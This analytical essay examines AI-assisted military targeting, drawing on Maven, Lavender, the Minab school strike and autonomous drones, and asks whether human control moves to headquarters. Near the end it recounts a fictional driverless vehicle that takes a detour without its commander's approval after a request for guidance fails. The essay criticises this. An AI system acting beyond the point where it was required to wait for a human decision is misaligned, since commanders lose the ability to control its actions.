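In a planned attack, the attacker largely sets the pace, whereas a ship's crew must respond before an incoming missile hits. Most of the attacker's targets are buildings, bases and radars that will still be there tomorrow, so staff who need another hour to check a barracks can usually take it. They have less time when a target may move. A mobile missile launcher may drive off minutes after firing, and a commander in hiding may spend only one night at an address. Time may also be short for fixed targets if the attacker wants to hit many at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them.

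Decision-support systems help in all these cases. They also let a headquarters attack many more targets in a day, so people may rush their checks even when no target is about to escape.

### From sensor data to a list of targets

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI into military use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations, interviews and company documents to describe how the system works.

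The software first gathers data from many sources, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM) connected it to 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A map shows the targets alongside friendly forces and what the military knows about civilians in the area. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

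A large language model summarises documents and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. At the start of the Iran war in February 2026, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff prioritise them. A reviewer needs to know whether a target ranks high because the evidence is strong or only because commanders badly want to destroy that kind of target.

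Armed forces want help from software because they collect far more data than people can look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Suppose a target used to take ten hours of work, with 18 minutes for analysis and the rest for gathering information. If software makes the gathering ten times faster, the whole job takes about an hour and a quarter. Staff can use the saved time to examine each target more closely, or to process almost eight times as many targets with the same 18 minutes of analysis for each.

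In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven software matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. The exercises are good evidence of speed, but CSIS doesn't report how many wrong targets either cell chose, which it would need to do to support its conclusion about rigour.

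### Who approves the targets

In the American system, most of the approval for a planned strike happens at the operational level. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of Iranian targets, which the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Intelligence agencies in Washington supply much of the data. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck the targets and can send doubtful ones for a closer comparison of satellite images. The crew that launches the missile receives coordinates.

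Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let people do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that a human always made the final decision on what to strike and when (quoted in Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). His assurance establishes that people were in the loop, but not whether they spent one minute or two hours on each target.

The authority to approve targets can also move down the chain of command. The Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security staff. A junior commander can decide faster and may know the area better, but usually has fewer lawyers and analysts to consult.

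According to Vision of Humanity, analysts in Israel check the targets that software proposes and pass those they accept to a more senior intelligence officer, who can confirm the strike. In principle, two people therefore examine each target before a strike, but how much protection this gives depends on how each of them examines it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used targeting programs in Gaza including the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

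According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage it marked as many as 37,000. In the first weeks of the war, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the magazine's findings that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases.

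The army denied this, saying it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its orders required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, since a program can cross-reference records and produce a score from them. They can't both be right about the checks, because nobody can examine a person's file independently in 20 seconds. The officers' accounts are anonymous, but they are specific and come from several people. The army has not published records showing how long reviews took. It may have given the orders it described, and hurried staff may not have followed them.

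If the reported figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. With a 10 per cent error rate, around 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking that the target is a man would remove the women among them, but not a male civil servant or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. These figures cover the people the software marked, and the number whom the army attacked on its recommendation is not public.

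At 20 minutes per name, the same review would take about 12,300 hours. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish it in just over two weeks. The army may not have had that many analysts to spare, and some of the suspects would have moved in the meantime. Commanders could still have reviewed the most important names properly and left the others for later.

### How long a reviewer has

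The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The number of people who reviewed them is not public, but the time available per target can be calculated for different numbers of reviewers.

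| Arrangement for 1,000 targets | Time for each check |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers on duty throughout, 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on duty, two must check every target, 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in total, working in three shifts, 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on duty, two must check every target, 48 hours | 29 minutes |
| 84 reviewers on duty, two must check every target, 24 hours | 1 hour |

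The 86 seconds is the average interval between targets struck, not the time anyone spent on a target. Staff had prepared many of the targets well before the war. But preparation done years earlier is useful only if someone confirms shortly before the strike that it is still correct, which takes time.

A commander can change every number in the table except the length of a day. Keeping 84 reviewers on duty around the clock requires about 250 people in three shifts. That is a lot for one headquarters, but far fewer than the 2,000 people in the targeting cell of 2003. A commander without the extra people could attack 500 targets on the first day instead of 1,000, which would give each reviewer twice as long per target. Both choices fall under operational oversight, and individual reviewers have no say in them.

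The pace slowed. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's total for the first 38 days as more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. With 20 reviewers on duty, that would allow about 84 minutes to review each target. The later targets may also have needed more review time, since staff had less time to prepare a target they had only just found.

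A fast start can have military value. It can destroy missiles before they are fired, and the first day's targets included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who would presumably have gone into hiding after a slower opening. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), argues that leaders nonetheless confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. O'Connor also cites reporting that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. This makes it harder to argue that the military could not spare an extra hour to check a building, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

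### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base.

Estimates of the death toll vary. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and soon raised the figure to 168, and by mid-March Iranian officials had said at least 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and gave a range of 157 to 168 deaths (AP, 2026). A UN mission also counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

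The error fairly clearly came from outdated data. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation in March. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, and a sports field, public entrances and brightly painted walls appeared.

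An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it. According to The Decoder, the analyst used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the people who prepared the strike never received the information.

The staff also had a lot to review. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites Washington Post reporting that the staff had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. Analysts could not update all the records before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

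But the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack. If the records were not ready, commanders could have postponed it, or attacked that day and left out the buildings with old records. There may have been good reasons to hit Khamenei that morning, but none of them required hitting this building at the same time. Even if the building had still belonged to the Guard, commanders could have struck it a week later.

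Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti blamed people and argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI. Bloomberg published their account, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also lists compressed timelines among the failures.

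Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Both points come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting.

The accounts from March and September are compatible. People created the faulty record and failed to correct it, and the software used it. Some staff then relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the site, while Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets independently. Both statements can be true if the software recommended a site already on the military's list.

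By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the investigating general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the attack, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the report would come out at the appropriate time. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. Until it publishes the Minab report, everything known about AI's part in the strike comes from officials, most of them unnamed.

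Staff cuts may have contributed. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office that worked on protecting civilians, and AP quotes Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, as saying that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one.

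A larger team might have found the school, but the cuts cannot be the whole explanation. The analyst's note was from 2019, and the building stayed on the target list while the Pentagon had more people working on civilian harm. Bryant also said that when he worked there, staff already knew the no-strike lists were out of date.

### When every check uses the same record

If a careful reviewer had spent 29 minutes on the Minab building using only the target database, every check would have supported the attack, and another hour with the same file would have added very little. The reviewer could have confirmed that the coordinates matched the building in the file, that the weapon suited its size, and that the building was not on the no-strike list. Even the estimate of civilian harm would have been misleading, because it depends on what staff think the building is.

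Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are out of date, and a reviewer who looks at fresh evidence, such as a new satellite image, notices 80 per cent of them. A reviewer who looks only at the database notices none.

| Check | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, database only | 10 |
| Two reviewers, database only | 10 |
| One reviewer with fresh evidence | 2 |
| Two reviewers with separate fresh evidence | 0.4 |

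One reviewer with a recent image is therefore much more useful than two who read the same record, even though requiring two approvals sounds stricter. The last row is also right only if the two reviewers miss different things, which is unlikely if both have the same blurred photograph.

People in the field can have the same problem without any software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. The reports came from different people, but once everyone expected the enemy from one direction, each report seemed to confirm the others. Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, although he opposes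 letting it decide whether to fire.

Software could help by showing the age and origin of each piece of evidence. A reviewer who saw that the building's label was more than ten years old, and that the other entries had all been copied from it, would at least know what to ask for. The software could also compare old and new images and search public sources for the name of a school or clinic.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes of this kind, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

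These changes could improve the review considerably, even with the same staff. Suppose the software flags 50 of the 1,000 targets, including eight of the ten with outdated records. Twenty reviewers could spend two hours on each flagged target and still have 24 minutes for each of the other 950, compared with 29 minutes per target if they divided their time equally. They would probably find most of the eight outdated records.

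The two unflagged errors would then be harder to catch. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old data even before it did so. Now that it does, they have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound. People in automation-bias experiments often missed what a computer failed to flag. A commander could reduce the risk by requiring a recent image for every target, flagged or not.

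Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If staff remove a school from one strike plan but nobody changes its database record, the school can reappear in the next plan. Someone therefore has to be responsible for updating the database whenever a flag is confirmed, the step that failed after 2019.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An error can occur before anyone proposes a target. In September 2026, CNN reported that during the war with Iran the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence report was "entirely false". According to Keating's account of the CNN story, military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one source thought the incident had almost started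 a war.

The error arose above the tactical level, in the assessment that gave commanders their reason to act, so approval of each use of force at the tactical level would have been little protection. A pilot or boarding team could have watched the right ship, followed the rules of engagement and made no mistake. They could have learned what the cargo was only by going on board, and boarding itself risked a conflict with China.

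Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light are not yet known. The analyst could have accepted a false answer without checking it, or checked it against sources that were also wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes this mistake easier to make because it gives them more confidence while making the sources harder to see.

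Unlike the Minab error, this one was caught in time. A boarding takes hours to organise, which gave someone time to question the report. A headquarters that used software to shorten every stage of planning would have less time to catch such a mistake. It could compensate by requiring a second, independent source for any report that might lead to a clash with another major power.

### Britain's plans for faster targeting

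Britain wants to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. For example, a ship's radar might find a target that an aircraft or drone then attacks.

Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues in *Autonomous military targeting* that British plans raise concerns about human control and civilian casualties. The concern about control is reasonable, although faster targeting need not mean less checking. Suppose a strike now takes an hour, with 50 minutes spent passing messages between incompatible systems and ten minutes on human review. Connecting the systems could cut the total to about ten minutes without shortening the review. If the Ministry of Defence then asked for strikes within two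 minutes, the review would have to be shortened.

Militaries that use the software will have to decide how much checking remains. Janes reports that Palantir's platform can automate every step between sensor and weapon except a person's approval of the target. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Janes that a human remained in the loop, but that the system could adapt to what a military required. A small screen may be enough for approving a strike on a tank that the soldier can see, but it is a poor way to review a building that the soldier knows only from a label.

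British policy allows either approach, because the defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI accepts limits set beforehand as a form of human involvement. To judge whether the targeting web keeps enough human control, Parliament would need to know the minimum evidence required for each type of target, who can waive that requirement, and whether a person presses the final button.

### Whether such systems can reduce civilian harm

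Supporters of these systems have a reasonable case, because people working alone miss things, as they did in Minab, and software can compare more images and documents than any staff could. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that AI could help commanders understand the situation better and make more informed decisions, but warns of significant risks. Software that recognised a playground, or detected that a target's label was ten years old, could prevent an attack that a tired analyst would have approved.

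There is much less evidence that this has happened in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars of early American use of Maven in Somalia, found that civilian harm had increased when the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the United States also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and looser rules could have led to more civilian deaths on their own. Supporters would still need evidence from cases like Somalia, and so far this case does not support their view.

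A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If a headquarters hits 100 targets a day and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes two wrong strikes a day. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, it makes ten. At ten times the pace, the error rate has to fall by nine-tenths to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. A faster campaign might end some wars sooner and with fewer strikes in total, but the war with Iran had lasted almost nine months by late November.

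Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this type of error if it merely copied existing procedures. Lewis said companies do not supply tools designed to protect civilians because militaries rarely ask for them. The changes to Maven after Minab suggest that companies can supply such tools when asked.

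Lewis thinks the greatest danger is failing to examine the results of strikes. Without such reviews, a military cannot tell whether its software is making errors more or less common. Overton similarly complains that Britain's defence ministry does not record civilian harm. A useful comparison would show the number of wrong strikes per thousand before and after a military adopted a new system, separately for buildings and moving targets. No armed force has published such figures for Maven, Lavender or the Gospel.

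## Does control move up the chain of command as autonomous functions spread?

In the air war against Iran, commanders set the pace of the campaign, and the pace determined how long a reviewer could spend on each target. A captain who puts a ship's gun on automatic in the morning likewise makes one decision that covers every shot until someone reverses it. If more weapons come to work like this, human control may be moving from the operator's console to headquarters. The argument for this has four premises:

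1. Some engagements are too fast or too numerous for a person to decide each one.
2. As more weapons gain autonomous functions, more engagements are of this kind.
3. The outcomes of these engagements depend mostly on limits and settings that people fixed beforehand.
4. The people who fix the limits and settings have the knowledge and authority to control the outcome.

If all four are true, human control belongs mainly at the operational level. A government that accepted this would worry less about whether an operator approves each shot and more about who set the limits and how carefully they checked them.

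### How many drones one person can handle

Hardly anyone disputes that some engagements are too fast. Numbers alone can have the same effect. Suppose each drone in a group needs a 30-second human decision every two minutes. For 20 drones,

people needed = 20 × 30 / 120 = 5

so one person can handle four drones. That person gets no pause, and the requests have to arrive in a perfectly even rhythm. If they arrive at random moments, they form a queue, and the average wait before the operator even looks at a request is

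wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where s is the time each decision takes and u is the share of the time that the operator is busy. With two drones the operator is busy half the time and a request waits 15 seconds on average. With three drones the wait is 45 seconds, and with four the queue keeps growing for as long as the mission lasts. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, two drones may be the practical limit.

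An armed force that wants more drones per person can shorten each decision or let the software make most of them:

| Arrangement | Drones per person, at most | Decisions a person makes |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case, in 30 seconds | 4 | All |
| A person decides every case, in 5 seconds | 24 | All, with little time to check anything |
| Software refers one case in ten to a person, who takes 30 seconds | 40 | One in ten |

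The operator with 24 drones is in the loop for every decision, and the operator with 40 for fewer than half. In both cases the software's settings influence the outcome more than they do with four drones.

This supports the second premise only for functions that select and engage targets. Other autonomous functions can have the opposite effect. A drone that steers itself round trees, for example, frees its pilot to look at the target and may give the pilot more time to decide.

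### Where autonomous weapons are spreading

Ukraine has used fully autonomous attack drones in combat at least once. New Scientist reported the test on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). In 2024, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

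Nobody appears to have watched the attacks, so the account relies on what the piloted drones found afterwards and on a manufacturer's word. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, wanting changes to Ukraine's rules, which Small Wars Journal reports prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. A Ukrainian commander, quoted by the news site InternetUA, said that the unit's pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

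Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites earlier reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions use force without human approval in the last stage of flight. This may comply with the rules if a person has already picked the target and the drone only finishes the attack, much as a homing missile does, but it would break them if the drone picks the target.

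Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. If one person had to approve all 64 interceptions within a minute, they would have less than a second to decide on each.

Russia may have gone further by letting AI choose the final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove this after examining wreckage from drone attacks, including one on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) states that operators had programmed the small winged drone used in that attack to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew with no communications link. It hit a building on the way. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian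 drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the drone used a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can get through resale markets. Export controls may therefore do little to slow the spread of such drones.

Jamming probably explains why the drone flew without a pilot, since an enemy cannot cut a radio link that the drone does not use. Neither speed nor numbers can explain it, because a petrol station does not move and one pilot can control one drone. The first premise must therefore also cover a third kind of engagement, in which a person would have time to decide but cannot communicate with the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone has lost its link, only what people did before launch can still affect the outcome.

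The United States is preparing for many more uncrewed weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

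*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, although according to the memorandum the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers, with no mention of who approves an engagement. The plan is good evidence that American crews will have more drones to look after, but not that they will stop approving shots.

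Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would leave people very little time to decide whether to fire. In one of Wright's calculations, giving them 30 seconds raised the mass of each orbiting interceptor satellite from about 2.6 tonnes to 10.9 tonnes. With 2,000 satellites to launch, the government would save a great deal of money by deciding beforehand when to fire. But someone would have to write a rule on which launches count as attacks, and a rocket carrying a satellite climbs under power for several minutes, as a missile does. Shooting down another country's rocket by mistake could start a war, so a president would have good reason not to leave that rule to a regional commander. Control would then move past the operational level to the strategic one.

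These cases support the second premise more as a forecast than as a description of current practice. Defences have engaged missiles automatically for decades, but attack drones that choose their own targets are still rare enough that single examples make the news.

### When the situation changes after launch

The outcome of an automatic engagement depends on both the limits people set and what enters the area while the weapon is active. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* As they describe it, commanders exercise meaningful human control while planning an attack, and the weapon may then act without further human involvement.

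They accept that this can work to some extent for planned attacks on targets that staff know about and can map. It helps little with targets that turn up during the day, because nobody has examined them. They argue that the state still has a duty to protect any civilians present, but its people can no longer influence events to do so. The ICRC also rejected the wider loop in 2019, saying it did not adequately capture the control that humanitarian law requires.

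Amoroso and Tamburrini think the problem is worst for weapons that loiter. Suppose staff have established that one civilian vehicle crosses an area every ten hours on average. If the crossings are independent of one another, the chance that at least one vehicle enters within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

| Time the weapon is active | One crossing every 10 hours | One crossing every 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
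| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| 2.5 hours, as with Harpy | 22% | 6% |
| 9 hours, as with Harpy NG | 59% | 20% |

A vehicle in the area will not necessarily lead to a mistaken attack. Harpy homes in on radars and does not target lorries, although it may still kill the driver of a lorry that is passing a radar. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because civilians do not travel at random in a war. When shelling starts, a whole village may leave by the same road, possibly while the weapon is overhead.

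The table also contains the best reply to the objection. A commander who shortens the mission from nine hours to half an hour cuts the chance from 59 per cent to 5, and choosing a quieter area as well cuts it to about 1 per cent. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar exception, accepting limits set beforehand if the area and time are so narrow that a person can reliably be said to have made every targeting decision. For example, several missiles might divide up among themselves a particular line of enemy tanks that a person has chosen.

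Amoroso and Tamburrini would not extend the exception to one mode of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box its operator has drawn. The missile cannot loiter, so firing it into an empty box would waste it, and the operator needs good reason to believe a target is there. They call this a borderline case but conclude that the missile, not the operator, selects the target.

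An early version of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force therefore issued an urgent request for laser guidance, so that a person could select the target. Letting the missile select targets within a set area might have been acceptable against a column of tanks on an empty plain, but not in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians used the same roads and often the same kinds of vehicle.

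So the third premise holds only for some engagements. Limits set earlier determine most of the outcome when the area is small, the time is short and nothing else there resembles the target. When a system operates over a busy district for several hours, the outcome depends heavily on who happens to pass through, which nobody controls.

### Whether the people who set the limits know enough

When a decision moves up the chain of command, the people making it have wider knowledge but often lack local knowledge, unless the two levels talk to each other. Soldiers in a village may know that people fetch water at dawn from an unmapped well beside the road, while headquarters may know about an incoming relief flight that the soldiers have not heard about. On the night the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, the sailors did not understand the plan for returning aircraft, and higher command had received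 poor information about the ship's failing equipment.

Authority can be split between a weapon's operators and its designers. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had the power to hold fire. But years earlier, engineers had written the criteria the system used to label the jet a missile, and no commander in Iraq had chosen those criteria. An important part of control had moved out of the chain of command to the engineers.

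Control could move up the chain of command more often with software that learns from examples. A commander can choose the area and the hours, but usually cannot change how the software recognises a lorry. The commander must then decide whether to use the weapon at all, relying on test results from places that may look quite different from the chosen area.

Moving control up the chain of command also moves the workload up. Suppose a staff has to review the limits on 60 systems every four hours, and each review takes ten minutes. That is 600 minutes of work every 240 minutes, which requires two and a half officers on duty at all times. If the front is moving and the limits need hourly review, the staff needs ten officers. A staff with only two will start to renew limits without checking them. This is the same failure as an operator approving targets by reflex, except that each signature covers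 every engagement for hours.

Proportionality is even harder to settle in advance, because it requires a judgement about each attack. A commander setting limits does not yet know how much military value the target will have or who will be near it.

Suppose a commander approves limits in advance that permit 100 attacks, and staff expect an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per attack. If every attack carries the same small risk, the commander can reasonably judge them together. But the average is also 0.1 if 99 attacks harm nobody and one kills ten people. That one attack may be unlawful, and a person who could see the ten people would call it off. Advance approval is therefore safe only if the worst attack the limits allow would be proportionate.

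This requirement is easy to meet for missiles approaching over open sea. In a town, the limits may have to be so narrow that the commander is in effect choosing the individual target. Roorda answers that staff who cannot find suitable limits must use another weapon. That is right in law, but it also means that control from above is possible only in some situations.

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Commanders can have the knowledge and authority they need, particularly when planning a deliberate strike, which relies heavily on surveillance, but the spread of autonomous weapons does not guarantee that they will.

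### One setting shared by 500 units

A commander who controls many weapons through one setting also repeats any mistake in all of them. Suppose an army has 500 units and each setting has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Whether the units have separate settings or share one, the average number of faulty units is five, but the usual results are very different:

| Arrangement | Average number of faulty units | Chance that no unit is faulty | Chance that all 500 are faulty |
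|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent settings | 5 | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| Five independent settings, each for 100 units | 5 | 95% | One in ten billion |
| One shared setting | 5 | 99% | 1% |

If each unit's settings are independent, the army almost always has a few faulty units, but it has more than ten only about 1% of the time. Commanders can plan for that, for instance by placing units so that they cover for one another. If all units share a setting, there is usually no fault, but in the rare bad case every unit has the same one. Units then cannot cover for one another, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it everywhere.

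Sharing a setting has advantages too. An army with 500 hours for checking can spend one hour on each of 500 units' separate settings, or all 500 hours on one setting that the units share. If the longer check reduces the chance of an error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the average number of faulty units falls from five to 0.5, although an error in the shared setting would still affect all 500. A shared setting is also quicker to correct once someone has found the fault.

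Armed forces can limit the harm from a faulty change by introducing it in stages. If 25 of 500 units use a new setting for a week before the rest, a fault that shows up in that week affects only those 25. This would catch software that labels every gull a drone, but it would probably miss software that mislabels a friendly jet flying with a broken transponder, because such a jet might not fly past during the trial.

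The five-setting arrangement in the table looks like a good compromise, but it depends on the settings being independent. Five teams that use the same test data and the same supplier could easily make the same mistake. If the Autonomous Warfare Command leads the American services to buy the same drones with the same software, their settings will be easier to check, but errors in them will spread further. The services' current scattered programmes are wasteful, but they give some protection against a common fault.

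### Meaningful human command

Another way to handle changing circumstances is to have the weapon return a decision to a person under certain conditions. For example, a drone might need human approval if it detects more people than expected near its target. The limits set earlier would still govern routine cases, and a person would judge the unusual ones.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) build this into a broader proposal based on *mission command*, a practice with Prussian origins that NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat autonomous machines in much the same way. Their title echoes that of Devitt's 2023 paper, but they concentrate on giving the machine the commander's intent rather than on listing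 permitted actions in advance, as Devitt did.

They oppose constant supervision partly because it needs a permanent radio link, which an enemy can jam, and because it loses the speed that was one reason for automating. They also argue that armies already hold commanders answerable for subordinates who act out of sight, so a machine under command would fit into an existing system.

A fictional rescue illustrates the proposal. A commander has to send an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above a set level, and consult the commander about any route change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

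The vehicle slows down because it is raising dust. That adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative a commander would expect from a good human subordinate. It was probably the right decision for a wounded soldier, since waiting by the tree might have been fatal. It is a worrying model for weapons, because the condition that should have returned the decision to a person failed the one time it applied, and approval after the act cannot change it. If an attack drone needed approval to leave its permitted area and lost its link at the boundary, few commanders would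 want it to leave anyway.

Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what a weapon does if its request for a human decision goes unanswered. An attack drone can usually turn back, which means missing a target, but a ship's gun that stops firing may let a missile through. No single response suits both, and whatever the staff choose becomes another setting fixed in advance. Conditions that return decisions to a person make the third premise less true only while the link works.

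Such conditions can also fail when too many drones meet them at once. If each of 20 drones refers a 30-second decision to its operator every 20 minutes, the operator is busy only half the time. But if a column of refugees appears and all 20 drones ask at once, the last request waits nine and a half minutes. The event that makes human judgement necessary also overloads the operator. A staff can prepare for this by keeping spare operators, or by making all the drones hold fire until someone has dealt with the requests.

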